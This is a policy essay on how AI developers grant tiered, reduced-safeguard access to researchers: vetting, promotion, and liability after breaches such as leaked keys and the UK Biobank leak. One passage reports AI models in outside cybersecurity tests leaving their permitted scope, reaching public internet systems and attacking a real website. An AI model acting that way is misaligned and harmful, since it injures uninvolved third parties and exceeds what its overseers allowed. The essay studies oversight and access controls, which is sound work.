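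By early 2013 the programme had added another check for the most dangerous agents, which it calls Tier 1. Laboratories must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* says the aim is to reduce the risk from insiders, such as an infiltrator posing as a researcher or an employee coerced or manipulated into handing over material or expertise. The programme also requires ways for staff to report worrying behaviour, both their own and their colleagues'. Its advice on personnel recommends that the official who certifies someone's suitability be outside that person's line of management, for example an occupational doctor or a human resources specialist.

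The suitability assessment examines the same person as the FBI's check, but it draws on colleagues' observations as well as records. A scheme can therefore get a useful second opinion on an individual without also having to approve an institution or project. This approach depends on colleagues who could notice problems, and independent researchers usually have none.

### All of them, or any one of them

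In all these regimes, an applicant must get every required approval. Other schemes accept any one of several approvals. Security practitioners can get access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue through their own identity check or through an approved organisation, but OpenAI's biological programme requires both an eligible researcher and an approved organisation.

Accepting any one of several approvals helps honest applicants by letting them choose the route that fits their circumstances, but dishonest applicants will choose the easiest. Such a scheme is at most as strict as its weakest check, while a scheme that requires every approval is at least as strict as its strictest check.

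Accepting alternative forms of evidence does little harm when they establish the same fact about equally well. The UK's proposed criteria accept either a degree or two years of research experience, because both are evidence that someone can analyse data. Anthropic similarly accepts different kinds of evidence of testers' skill. Problems arise when one approval can replace another that covers something different. If a developer accepts either a passport check or a review of the institution's security, an applicant who shows a passport never has to prove that their laptop is secure. For deep access, a scheme would do better to require proof of identity, security and a suitable purpose, and to allow more than one way of proving each.

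### What three checks cost and catch

This example illustrates the trade-off, and all its figures are invented. A developer expects 400 researchers from 40 institutions and 60 independent researchers, who together propose 150 projects a year. Checking a person takes 2 hours, an institution 40 hours and a project 10 hours.

- People: 460 × 2 = 920 hours
- Institutions: 40 × 40 = 1,600 hours
- Projects: 150 × 10 = 1,500 hours

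The three kinds of approval together take 4,020 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. The workload falls after the first year if the developer lets approvals of people and institutions last longer than a year, as the Home Office does. The 40 hours spent approving an institution average 8 hours a year over five years.

Suppose the person check misses 30% of applicants who intend to misuse the access, the institution check misses 50% and the project check misses 40%. If the checks make their mistakes independently, then out of 100 such applicants, 30 get past the person check, 15 of those get past the institution check, and 6 of those get past the project check.

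The same three checks can do much worse. The 30 who pass the person check may be the ones with real jobs and convincing plans, and so pass the other two checks as well. All 30 then get access, and the developer has spent another 3,100 hours without stopping anyone else. With real checks, the share who get access would probably be between 6% and 30%.

Requiring all three approvals also excludes more honest applicants than requiring any one of them. If the person, institution and project checks wrongly refuse 5%, 10% and 20% of honest applicants, and do so independently, 68.4% will pass all three (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80).

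| What the developer requires | Hours | Bad applicants who get in, if errors are independent | Bad applicants who get in, if errors coincide | Honest applicants who pass, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 920 | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| Person and institution | 2,520 | 15% | 30% | 85.5% |
| Person and project | 2,420 | 12% | 30% | 76% |
| All three | 4,020 | 6% | 30% | 68.4% |
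| Any one of the three | Up to 4,020 | 79% | 50% | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that applicants try every route until one works.

If the person and project checks are independent, together they let in 12% of bad applicants and take 2,420 hours, while three checks that all fail on the same applicants let in 30% and take 4,020 hours. Even the weakest independent pair, the institution and project checks, would let in only 20%. So a developer with time for one more improvement may gain more by using a different source of evidence for an existing check than by adding a new check.

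The percentages for honest applicants apply only to those who can attempt every check. If all 400 affiliated researchers were honest, about 274 would pass all three checks, but none of the 60 independent researchers would, because they have no institution to check. A mistake about an institution also affects all its researchers. Institutions in the example have ten researchers on average, so four wrong refusals would shut out about 40 people.

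Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how many bad applicants there are and how much harm one could do. Suppose that 4 of the 400 affiliated researchers are bad. The person check alone would let in 1.2 of them on average, and three independent checks would let in 0.24, or about one fewer. The extra checks would also take the developer 3,100 more hours and wrongly refuse about 105 more honest researchers. That might be worthwhile if the access included model weights, but it clearly would not be for something like Daybreak Blue, which barely changes how often the model completes the most dangerous requests.

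Appeals can let in some honest applicants who were wrongly refused. If appeals reversed half the wrongful refusals at each check, 83.4% of honest applicants would pass all three checks instead of 68.4%. The UK Statistics Authority's proposal gives refused researchers, processors and projects a right to appeal. Appeals would also let in a few more bad applicants, so they should consider new evidence rather than repeat the check with a more sympathetic reader.

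### Why checks fail together

Approvals based on the same evidence tend to contain the same mistakes. If the developer and the university both vet a postdoc by reading the same CV, and the project reviewer uses it to judge whether the plan is realistic, one false entry could mislead all three. NIH's security attestations have the same flaw when a signing official relies only on the scientist's form.

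Reviewers also influence each other. A reviewer who sees that a famous university has approved an applicant may check the proposal less carefully. Each reviewer may also assume that another has asked the awkward questions, such as who will be able to read the transcripts. The Home Office's rule that different people must fill the key roles helps with conflicts of interest, but it does not help if the same persuasive colleague misleads them all.

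A developer could make the checks on the postdoc more independent without adding any:

- It verifies identity itself instead of accepting the university's word.
- It confirms the postdoc's job by contacting the department through the university's public website, since a fraudulent applicant could supply a friend's telephone number.
- It has someone inspect the university's computer system, or hosts the work on its own.
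- It gives the research plan to a reviewer who has not yet seen the other results.

Reviewing a plan without seeing the applicant's record has a drawback. A reviewer who knows that the applicant has run similar studies can judge the method better, and one who doesn't may reject a good plan because it looks too ambitious. The reviewer could write down a view of the plan before reading the rest of the file.

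These checks would not catch an applicant whose post and proposal are genuine but who plans to sell the results, and a fourth would probably miss them too. The developer has a better chance with controls that don't depend on what the applicant says, such as hosting the work itself, relaxing the model's refusals on only one subject, and reading the logs during the study.

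## Deciding who moves up to deeper access

A developer that reads the logs during a study learns how a researcher uses the model, which it couldn't know when the researcher applied. It can use this evidence to decide whether to move a person, institution or project to a higher access tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both run tiers for security practitioners, but neither lists a clean record in a lower tier among the factors it considers for a higher one.

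### What a clean record proves

To move up, a researcher needs both the developer's trust and a reason to use deeper access. A clean record helps only with trust. The postdoc from the earlier example could behave perfectly for a year and still have no use for a model's weights. Anthropic advises customers to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for it.

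Good conduct is also better evidence that people are careful than that they mean well. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 members in its lowest tier, of whom ten intend to misuse the model and another 100 are honest but careless. Careless people don't hide what they do, so over six months 70 of them make a visible mistake, such as lending someone a login. Six of the ten who intend misuse know that the developer is watching, so they wait. The other four try something, and the developer catches three of them.

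If the developer drops everyone it caught, 927 members remain. The careless share falls from 10% to about 3%, but the share with bad intentions falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. Patient attackers and honest researchers both wait six months.

A record from one tier may also be weak evidence of how someone would behave in the next. In the August 2026 test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of advanced attack requests under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model open only to Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. A Blue member could work for a year and hardly ever receive a dangerous answer, so OpenAI would have little evidence of how that person handles one.

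An intermediate tier would help. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% of the same requests, but OpenAI now offers it only to customers who already have it and plans to remove it from the API in February 2027.

### Who earns the credit

Whether trust attaches to individuals, institutions or projects affects both what evidence supports a move to deeper access and who keeps the credit for that evidence. The table shows what would happen to the postdoc in each case.

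| Unit | Evidence for promotion | Who keeps the credit | If the postdoc changes employer | When the project ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Work within the agreed scope; flaws reported privately before publication; own mistakes reported promptly | The postdoc | The record moves with the postdoc, but the new lab's security is unknown | The record supports the next application |
| Institution | An outside audit of its computers; prompt removal of people who leave; breaches it reported itself | The university | The university keeps its tier, and the postdoc starts again elsewhere | The university keeps its tier |
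| Project | A finished first stage, with results that show why the next stage needs more access | The study | The study stays behind under a new leader, unless the developer and both universities agree to move it | The credit disappears unless the developer records it for someone |

The best evidence about an individual is probably how they handle a discovery. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of a robotics start-up, used GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue to look for flaws in a piece of software. Justicz, a security hobbyist, had found a flaw in the same code before. After two hours the model found a severe one that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the software and issued a fix.

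A developer could check much of a story like this against its own logs, but counting discoveries would be a poor way to decide who gets deeper access. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several flaws, so a count would partly measure how much money someone had. It would also encourage people to send maintainers many hasty reports.

A developer has a conflict of interest when it decides which safety researchers get deeper access, because they look for flaws in its own product. If a researcher reports a way around a model's safeguards and publishes an embarrassing paper about it, the company could hold the paper against them without admitting it. The criteria for deeper access should include how the researcher reported the problem and exclude how bad it made the company look.

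An institution's report of no breaches is hard to interpret, as NIH's experience with genetic data showed. A university that has reported two small mistakes may deserve more trust than one that has reported none. The developer can test some claims itself, for example by asking for a list of people who recently left and checking whether their accounts still send requests. The closest thing to promotion in AI safety research is Anthropic's work with the British and American government institutes, which grew from consultations into access to unprotected models, though without published criteria.

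A project should move up to deeper access on the basis of its results. Once the postdoc's first stage has shown that the classifier misses requests in some languages, asking for the classifier's scores is no longer speculative. If the results show instead that ordinary use would answer the remaining questions, the project should move down.

### When people move and projects end

Suppose a postdoc uses a model for two years without misusing it, then joins another university. If all the credit goes to the first university, it keeps a good reputation earned partly by someone who has left, and the postdoc starts at the new one with no track record. If a professor holds the access, the professor may get the credit for the postdoc's care.

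Anthropic and OpenAI both tie upper-tier access to the organisation. Under Anthropic's rules, a newcomer can join the approved team of an employer that already has Red Team Access, but their earlier conduct is not considered. At OpenAI, some people get extra access to newer models only because their employer holds Daybreak Red, and they lose it when they leave that employer.

A better arrangement would separate a researcher's record from their permission. When the postdoc leaves, the old university closes the account and the permission ends. The developer keeps a short record of the tiers the person has held, the dates and any confirmed breaches, which the person can cite when applying from the new university. The developer still has to check the new university's computers. British personal licences for animal research already move with the researcher in roughly this way. The record should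 leave out prompts, which may contain the old employer's unpublished work. The researcher should be able to see the record and correct mistakes.

The same record solves most of the problem when a project ends. Access to the model should stop on the agreed date, but the record should remain, because finishing on time, staying within the limits and handing in the results are useful evidence about a researcher. If the record lapses too, the developer has to repeat checks it has already made for each new study. Older records should still count for less, since a clean year with a less capable model in 2026 is weak evidence for granting access to a much stronger one in 2029.

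### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers

The table gives the position at the end of 2026. Neither company has published an equivalent set of tiers for AI safety researchers.

| Company and date | Tier | Who can get it | Published limit on users | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations; an individual's approval covers one person | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
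| | Red Team Access | Organisations only | 75 | Authorised attacks on systems, and writing the tools for them |
| | Specialized Access | Organisations only, after a review with the US government | 25 | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | None | Reduced refusals on some general-purpose models |
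| | Daybreak Red | Organisations; a few individuals have it as an exception but can't apply | None | Reduced refusals on newer general-purpose models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | None | GPT-6 Cyber |

GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

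Anthropic counts every administrator of an organisation's account towards its user limits, so a company with 15 administrators has room for only ten testers in Specialized Access.

The companies also divide access differently. Anthropic's three tiers differ in the kind of work they allow, and all of them cover its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. An individual with Defense Access therefore gets each new model but can't use it for attack work. OpenAI's tiers depend partly on the model, so an individual with Daybreak Blue can miss out on newer models without having done anything wrong.

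### How individuals fall behind

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. On Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and the two GPT-6.2 models, an individual with Blue gets the same safeguards as any other customer.

OpenAI had suggested that this would be temporary. When it limited Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers in September, it planned to widen access through Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", according to Fortune (2026). On 21 November, OpenAI was still promising to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers.

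By 30 November OpenAI had made part of that change. Blue users now get reduced refusals on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra if they work in an organisation approved for Daybreak Red. Everyone else on Blue still gets standard safeguards on those models. Even users in approved organisations need Red itself for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The promise to extend Astra to Blue customers had also gone, so individuals have no published date or route for getting the same access.

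OpenAI has also lowered the highest level of access that individuals can apply for. In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that customers approved through either the individual or the company route could express interest in the higher tiers. When OpenAI launched Blue and Red in August, it said both were open to approved individuals and organisations, but it now accepts Red applications only from organisations.

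OpenAI has a reasonable argument for limiting access to Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A passport check that was good enough for a weaker model may not be good enough for Astra. OpenAI accepts that its limits will block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Still, if the danger has risen, a developer could ask existing members for more evidence, whereas OpenAI has given individuals no way to qualify by providing it.

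Anthropic also raises its requirements, but in a way that members can meet. From 15 December 2026, everyone with Defense Access must use a phishing-resistant sign-in method and stop using long-lived API keys. Anthropic published the date in advance and told members which system to switch to.

### Should the top tiers be for organisations only?

Device control is the strongest reason to exclude individuals. When a model completes 95% of requests for advanced attack work, malware on one member's laptop could steadily collect working attacks. Anthropic's device and network rules for Red Team organisations address that risk, and Specialized Access adds managed devices with protection against malware. An individual could set up much of this at home, but nobody else could confirm it.

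The other reasons to favour organisations over individuals are weaker. Employers can run background checks, but a developer could also commission one on an individual. Organisations usually have more money to pay for harm, but that matters only if the developer can prove who caused it. They also give the developer fewer parties to watch, since one contract and one administrator can cover 75 people. But all 75 still use the model, and the developer is relying on someone else to watch most of them.

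Critics can fairly object that such a tier rewards size over competence. Justicz found a severe flaw and reported it properly, but he still can't apply for Daybreak Red unless his company does, while a large firm with mediocre testers can. Large firms can also lobby for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its Mythos Preview model, and that the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. In August OpenAI let companies including Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its cybersecurity tools into products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

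The developers have a commercial interest in who gets deeper access. Fortune described defensive cybersecurity as a revenue stream that OpenAI considers critical, and big customers spend more than hobbyists. OpenAI says that buying its services can't guarantee access to Daybreak. The public record doesn't show that either company sets its rules to please its best customers, but outsiders can't rule it out.

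Early access also makes further access easier to get. People with stronger models will find more flaws, and their firms can cite those discoveries as evidence of skill when they ask for the next tier. Anthropic accepts credit for a recently catalogued flaw as evidence from testing firms, but the credit has to be in the firm's own name, so a lone researcher's discoveries don't count there.

Anthropic's route for small firms answers part of the objection, since two certified testers with a year-old registered business and some recent work to show can reach the same tier as a bank. Anthropic is rewarding formal status, and size only indirectly. The route doesn't help someone who works alone or two excellent testers who started their firm last month. OpenAI has published no comparable route for small firms.

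Lacking access to the upper tier can also matter less than the gap between 2% and 95% suggests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and writing up flaws in a codebase, perhaps because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter reports. Justicz made his discovery with the lower tier. Lacking access is a much bigger loss for people who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and would be for a safety researcher who needs a model that complies with harmful requests.

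A developer could write its requirements in terms of controls and accept anyone who meets them. Few individuals could meet the device rules today, so the change might admit hardly anyone at first. But capable people could see which requirements they didn't meet, which they can't learn from an "organisations only" rule.

### A promotion procedure

A designer could put these pieces together as follows.

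1. Publish the criteria for each tier before anyone applies, with the evidence that counts for a person, an institution and a project, and the facts that rule an applicant out.
2. Ask what the current tier prevents. The applicant describes the blocked work and, where possible, supplies examples of refused requests.
3. Check the evidence for each unit separately, and repeat only the checks whose answers may have changed. A postdoc who has moved needs a check on the new lab but not another passport scan.
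4. Start with a trial at the higher tier, for example six weeks on one subject with a low cap on requests, while a member of staff reads a sample of the logs.
5. Decide by a fixed date and give the reasons in writing.
6. Put an end date on the grant. Access then drops back to the lower tier unless the holder shows that the need continues, and the person's record survives.
7. Let someone who had no part in a refusal review it.
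8. When a new model comes out, announce which grants extend to it and what the other members would have to add.

The trial has to suit the depth of access. A cap on requests does little to contain a helpful-only model, so a trial of one should take place on the developer's own computers with a member of staff present. METR's tester at Anthropic worked under roughly those conditions. A developer can't offer a trial of model weights, because it can't take them back at the end.

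Reviewing promotion requests is a modest amount of work. In the earlier invented example, a developer had 460 researchers. If a tenth of them asked for promotion each year and each request took 8 hours, including reading the logs, the total would be 368 hours a year, less than a quarter of a full-time job.

Neither company's programme contains all of this. Anthropic comes closest on published criteria because it lists the proofs it accepts for Red Team Access, though meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI gives only general factors, such as risk and intended use. Specialized Access is the only tier for which Anthropic asks applicants what they can't do in the tier below.

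Neither company describes a trial period for members. Anthropic could watch how applicants work in the lower tier while it reviews their request for a higher one, but it doesn't say that it does. OpenAI ran something like a trial with Astra, planning to monitor how the model performed among a small group before widening access. But this tested the model rather than its users, and OpenAI announced no way for members outside the group to earn a place in it.

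Neither set of published rules gives access a fixed end date. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies, but a member who behaves well and no longer needs the access keeps it. Older regimes do set time limits, such as the five-year limit on British project licences.

The companies are weakest on refusals. Refused applicants can sometimes try again, but neither company promises them a different reviewer, and someone who was misjudged the first time needs one. A right of appeal, like the one the UK Statistics Authority has proposed, would also show a developer where its criteria go wrong. If reviewers overturned 15 of the first 20 refusals appealed, the developer would know it was turning away people it should have promoted.

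## Assigning responsibility after a breach

Developers sometimes give access to people who misuse it or lose control of it. After a breach, the developer has to decide whom to tell, whose access to end and who should pay for any damage. Its options depend on whether it granted the access to a person, an institution or a project. The rules for assigning responsibility also affect how many breaches the developer hears about, because anyone who discovers one can work out the likely consequences before reporting it.

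### One leaked key under each unit

In this hypothetical breach, the evaluation organisation from the earlier example has 12 staff and uses a model with reduced refusals. On a Friday, an employee publishes the code for a paper and forgets that the files contain an API key. A stranger finds the key, gets working attack code from the model and uses it against a small company, which loses $2 million. On Monday, the employee notices 900 requests that nobody on the team sent.

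The stranger caused the loss but may never be found. The table shows what happens to everyone else, depending on whether an individual, an institution or a project held the grant.

| | Person | Institution | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The employee, who decides alone whether to tell the developer | The employee's manager, who decides whether to tell the developer | The project's lead, who decides whether to tell the developer |
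| Who loses access | The employee | Anyone from the employee to all 12 staff | Everyone on that evaluation |
| Who pays | The employee, as far as their savings go | The organisation, as far as its reserves and insurance go | Whoever signed for the project |
| Who else suffers | The small company, which recovers almost nothing | Colleagues, and governments waiting for other test results | Anyone waiting for that evaluation |
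| Who might hide it | The employee | The employee and the manager | The lead, if a report would end the study |

When an institution holds the grant, more people know about a leaked key, which makes the leak harder to hide. But the institution also has more to lose by reporting it, because the developer can suspend people who had nothing to do with the key.

In this case, project approval limits the damage better than approving individuals or institutions. A cap on requests might have stopped the stranger on Saturday, and an expired project would have had no working key to leak. But project approval does not settle the question of payment.

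### What OpenAI requires of organisations

OpenAI's terms for organisations in its cybersecurity programme put nearly all of the responsibility on the customer. An AI safety evaluator would normally negotiate its own agreement, so applying these terms to the leaked key is only an illustration. As they stood in August 2026, the terms of OpenAI committed an organisation to the following:

- It is responsible for everything that happens through its approved credentials, meaning its organisation ID, its API keys and the user accounts that OpenAI has approved.
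- It may not share those credentials with outsiders.
- It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of unauthorised use or reasonably suspects it.
- It must indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI has to pay to third parties because someone used the credentials in breach of the terms. This includes lawyers' fees.
- The limits on a customer's liability in OpenAI's ordinary services agreement do not apply.

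OpenAI has since retitled the application form *Request Daybreak Access*, and it may have revised the terms as well.

The cybersecurity programme has a stricter duty to notify than OpenAI's ordinary terms. In a version of those terms for US government buyers, approved in April, OpenAI (2026) asks customers to report unauthorised access "promptly" once they become aware of it. An organisation in the programme must immediately report a reasonable suspicion of it. So on the Monday, the evaluation organisation couldn't spend a week finding out what the 900 requests were before telling OpenAI.

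The terms make no exception for careful organisations, so on a plain reading, one that lost its key to a skilled thief owes as much as one that published it by mistake. The indemnity covers only claims against OpenAI. If the small company sued the evaluation organisation directly, ordinary law would decide the case.

An organisation also commits a material breach if it gives false information on its application form or fails to update that information. A firm that overstated its security to get access would therefore be in breach for the false statement, separately from the leak OpenAI was investigating.

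OpenAI reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary, including ending access without a refund. It can also ask for more documents or add conditions and let the organisation continue. The terms don't link the response to the seriousness of the breach or to how quickly the organisation reported it, so an applicant can't predict the consequences of reporting a breach honestly.

OpenAI does not require the indemnity from government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to it. For those customers, at least, it is willing to rely on a public body's standing and supervision without a promise of payment.

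### How much anyone can recover

An uncapped promise to cover losses is worth only what the organisation can pay. If the hypothetical evaluation organisation has $400,000 in reserves and insurance that pays out $1 million, it could cover $1.4 million of the $2 million loss before going bankrupt. An employee with $50,000 in savings could cover 2.5% of the loss. A large university could probably pay in full.

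Unlimited liability may also put off the wrong applicants. The director of a small evaluation organisation who reads the clause carefully and asks an insurer about it may decide not to apply, while one who signs without reading it will not be deterred and will probably be no more careful with the keys.

Penalties for individuals have to be mostly non-financial. The developer can ban the employee, and the ban may damage their career. If the employee acted deliberately, the state may prosecute.

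The Cambridge Analytica affair shows that an individual researcher may pay little after a breach. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a quiz app run by his own company, then passed it on. The university said he had assured it that he used none of its data or facilities. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy failures. It settled with Kogan without a fine, requiring him to delete the data and restricting his future conduct. An applicant's employer is responsible for the work only if it has signed an agreement to be. Many people associated Kogan with the university, but it was not a party to his arrangement with Facebook and had made Facebook no promises about the data.

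### When everyone loses access

The user limits in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme are a small, clear example of collective loss. In the Claude Console, Anthropic suspends the programme in every workspace of an organisation that exceeds its limit, so one administrator who adds a 76th person to Red Team Access stops the work of the other 75. An approved individual can't cause this kind of loss because individual access covers only one person.

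Under this rule, the Console counts the users, so nobody has to report anything, and the administrator can restore everyone's access by removing one person. But a team at its limit might share a login instead of asking for another seat, which would be a worse breach than the one the rule prevents.

UK Biobank imposed a far larger collective loss in 2026. The British charity holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers around the world study it. On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned the charity that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. The data did not include names or addresses, but the British technology minister, Ian Murray, said he could not guarantee that nobody could be identified, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and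 the charity believes nobody bought the data.

Murray told Parliament that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately and had since lost their access. By June the explanation had changed. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings, which traced the data in three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. The charity had approved an institution, a project and a list of people in each case. In two cases, however, the hospital's lead researcher reported that the seller had never registered with UK Biobank and had used a registered colleague's account. One of these sellers was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee.

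UK Biobank banned four hospitals and moved to close every project at two of them, including projects unconnected with the sale. It did not ban the university that one of the hospitals belongs to, but asked the university to make sure the hospital complied.

Two of the four hospitals, which had worked together on one project, may have lost access for something their staff did not do. UK Biobank found that it had supplied the dataset behind the listing to a different project at a hospital in Shanghai. However, a screenshot in the listing showed codes that UK Biobank had issued to the two banned hospitals, and nobody could explain how the codes got there. UK Biobank kept the ban in place and said it might reconsider when the investigation ended. A developer that suspends an institution on early evidence should expect some cases like this and should say when it will review the suspension.

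On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some lost running analyses, and others wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. The charity first expected to reopen in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, said in October that an independent security company had cleared the platform, but that the charity still needed approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) refers to a staged reopening in December.

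The closure was more a precaution than a punishment. UK Biobank had no system to check whether the files that researchers took off the platform contained volunteers' data, so any of them could have repeated the breach. It tried to limit the disruption by paying for researchers' data storage during the closure and extending all projects by six months, but this may not have helped those with fixed deadlines, such as for a thesis. An AI developer would also have to decide whether to suspend everyone's access if it learned that one tester had bypassed a control that applied to all its testers. It could shorten the suspension by having a replacement control ready.

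In Parliament, an MP complained that the sanctions on the institutions were too light. After hearing that the charity UK Biobank had blocked their access, the MP asked "is that it?" and whether the block was permanent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). UK Biobank's agreement with the hospitals let it audit them, but it could do little in practice to punish a hospital abroad except refuse to deal with it. The charity's oversight committee recommended a review of tougher sanctions on researchers. Separately, criminal investigators at Britain's data protection regulator began asking whether a third party had committed an offence.

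### Breaches at outside evaluators

The invented leak resembles an incident that Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026. A handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access at the time of the report.

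Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and had seen no sign that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person, screenshots and a live demonstration, so the details are less certain than those of the UK Biobank case. The public accounts do not show whether the contractor reported anything, or whether Anthropic penalised it.

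If the account is right, checking the contractor was not enough to control what one of its workers did with a login. Anthropic would have known whom to ban if the login had been in the worker's own name. But it could enforce promises only against the contractor and the worker, because the other forum members were not parties to any agreement.

In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents of a different kind at outside testers. AI models went beyond the boundaries of cybersecurity tests and reached systems on the public internet, though no researcher had tried to misuse a model. UK AISI ran one set of tests, and Irregular, a security testing company, ran the other.

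UK AISI had given the models internet access on purpose but had not told them exactly how they could use it. It detected the problem through its monitoring on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It found 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another developer. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection.

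Irregular had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. One model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests, and reported related incidents involving other developers' models. The affected third parties also received a warning.

Responsibility is harder to divide here than with a leaked key. The testers had built the environments, and the developers had built the models and agreed to run them with fewer safeguards. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of test conditions and more capable models. It thanked both organisations, announced no penalty for either, and promised clearer notification rules for future tests. It also promised to review how it agrees the scope of a test and decides on requests for internet access.

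Those rules matter because six days would be far too long under OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, which require immediate reporting. UK AISI may have had good reasons to wait, since 19 events involving two developers take time to investigate. A short first warning, followed by a full report, would let a developer check its other customers without forcing the evaluator to guess at the cause.

### Does liability make institutions watch their staff?

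In theory, an institution that is held responsible for its employees' mistakes will try to prevent them, and it is better placed to do so than the developer. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access partly for this reason.

The UK Biobank case gives only limited support for holding institutions responsible. Every institution on an approved project had signed an agreement to keep the data secure and not pass it on. Each also had to confirm every year that it was complying and that everyone with access was correctly registered. Even so, unregistered people used accounts at two hospitals, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data they no longer had a right to hold.

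Carelessness was more common than theft. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ Group article, reports that researchers repeatedly uploaded volunteers' data by accident when they published their code on GitHub, and that the charity sent at least 80 legal notices to have it removed. These mistakes closely resemble the invented leak, and the institutions' signatures did not prevent them.

But the institutions had little reason to expect consequences. UK Biobank apologised for not moving quickly enough to police how researchers used the data. A hospital that signs a form every year and never hears back concludes that nobody reads it. The evidence therefore bears more on unenforced liability than on liability in general.

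Events after the closure fit that reading. UK Biobank told users that it would restore access only to researchers and institutions that had completed training, filed their annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). By October most researchers had met the deletion requirements, but the charity still barred some who had not removed data from their private code repositories, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Researchers deleted the data once UK Biobank asked them to and made their access depend on it. Bad publicity may have helped too, and the claim that most complied came from the charity itself.

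UK Biobank has accepted researchers' word that they deleted the data, but it now plans to pay two outside organisations to report on whether they have. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the case that review before access is not enough, and that technical safeguards such as logs must come with institutional accountability for what happens to the data later.

Assigning responsibility helped after the breach. At one hospital, the lead researcher reported that staff had inspected every storage device the seller had used. At another, the lead researcher contacted a seller to obtain the dataset and help trace it. UK Biobank would have struggled to do either from Stockport. But it could not independently verify what the hospitals told it, and the hospitals had an obvious interest in describing the breach as the work of one person who had already deleted everything.

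An AI developer should attach liability to things it will check. It could ask the evaluation organisation for a list of current staff every three months and compare it with the accounts in use, or scan public code for its own keys. In the invented case, a scan might have found the leaked key on Friday night, before the stranger did.

### Do collective penalties discourage reporting?

A simple calculation shows why they might. Suppose that the evaluation organisation could keep quiet about the leaked key, and that a six-week suspension of all 12 staff would cost it $120,000 in lost work. If the developer later discovered the leak and found that the organisation had hidden it, permanent removal would cost $600,000. Considering only these costs, it should report the leak if

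*cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it*

With these figures, reporting costs an organisation less on average than concealment only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the developer would instead replace the key and suspend one employee for a few days, at a cost of $6,000, reporting costs less whenever the chance is above 1%. The narrower penalty therefore gives even an organisation that expects to avoid discovery a financial reason to report.

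Unlimited liability should encourage an organisation to report a breach early, because the possible damage grows each day the access key keeps working. But if the harm has already happened, a report may let the victim trace the attack to the organisation, which would then lose far more from liability than from the suspension.

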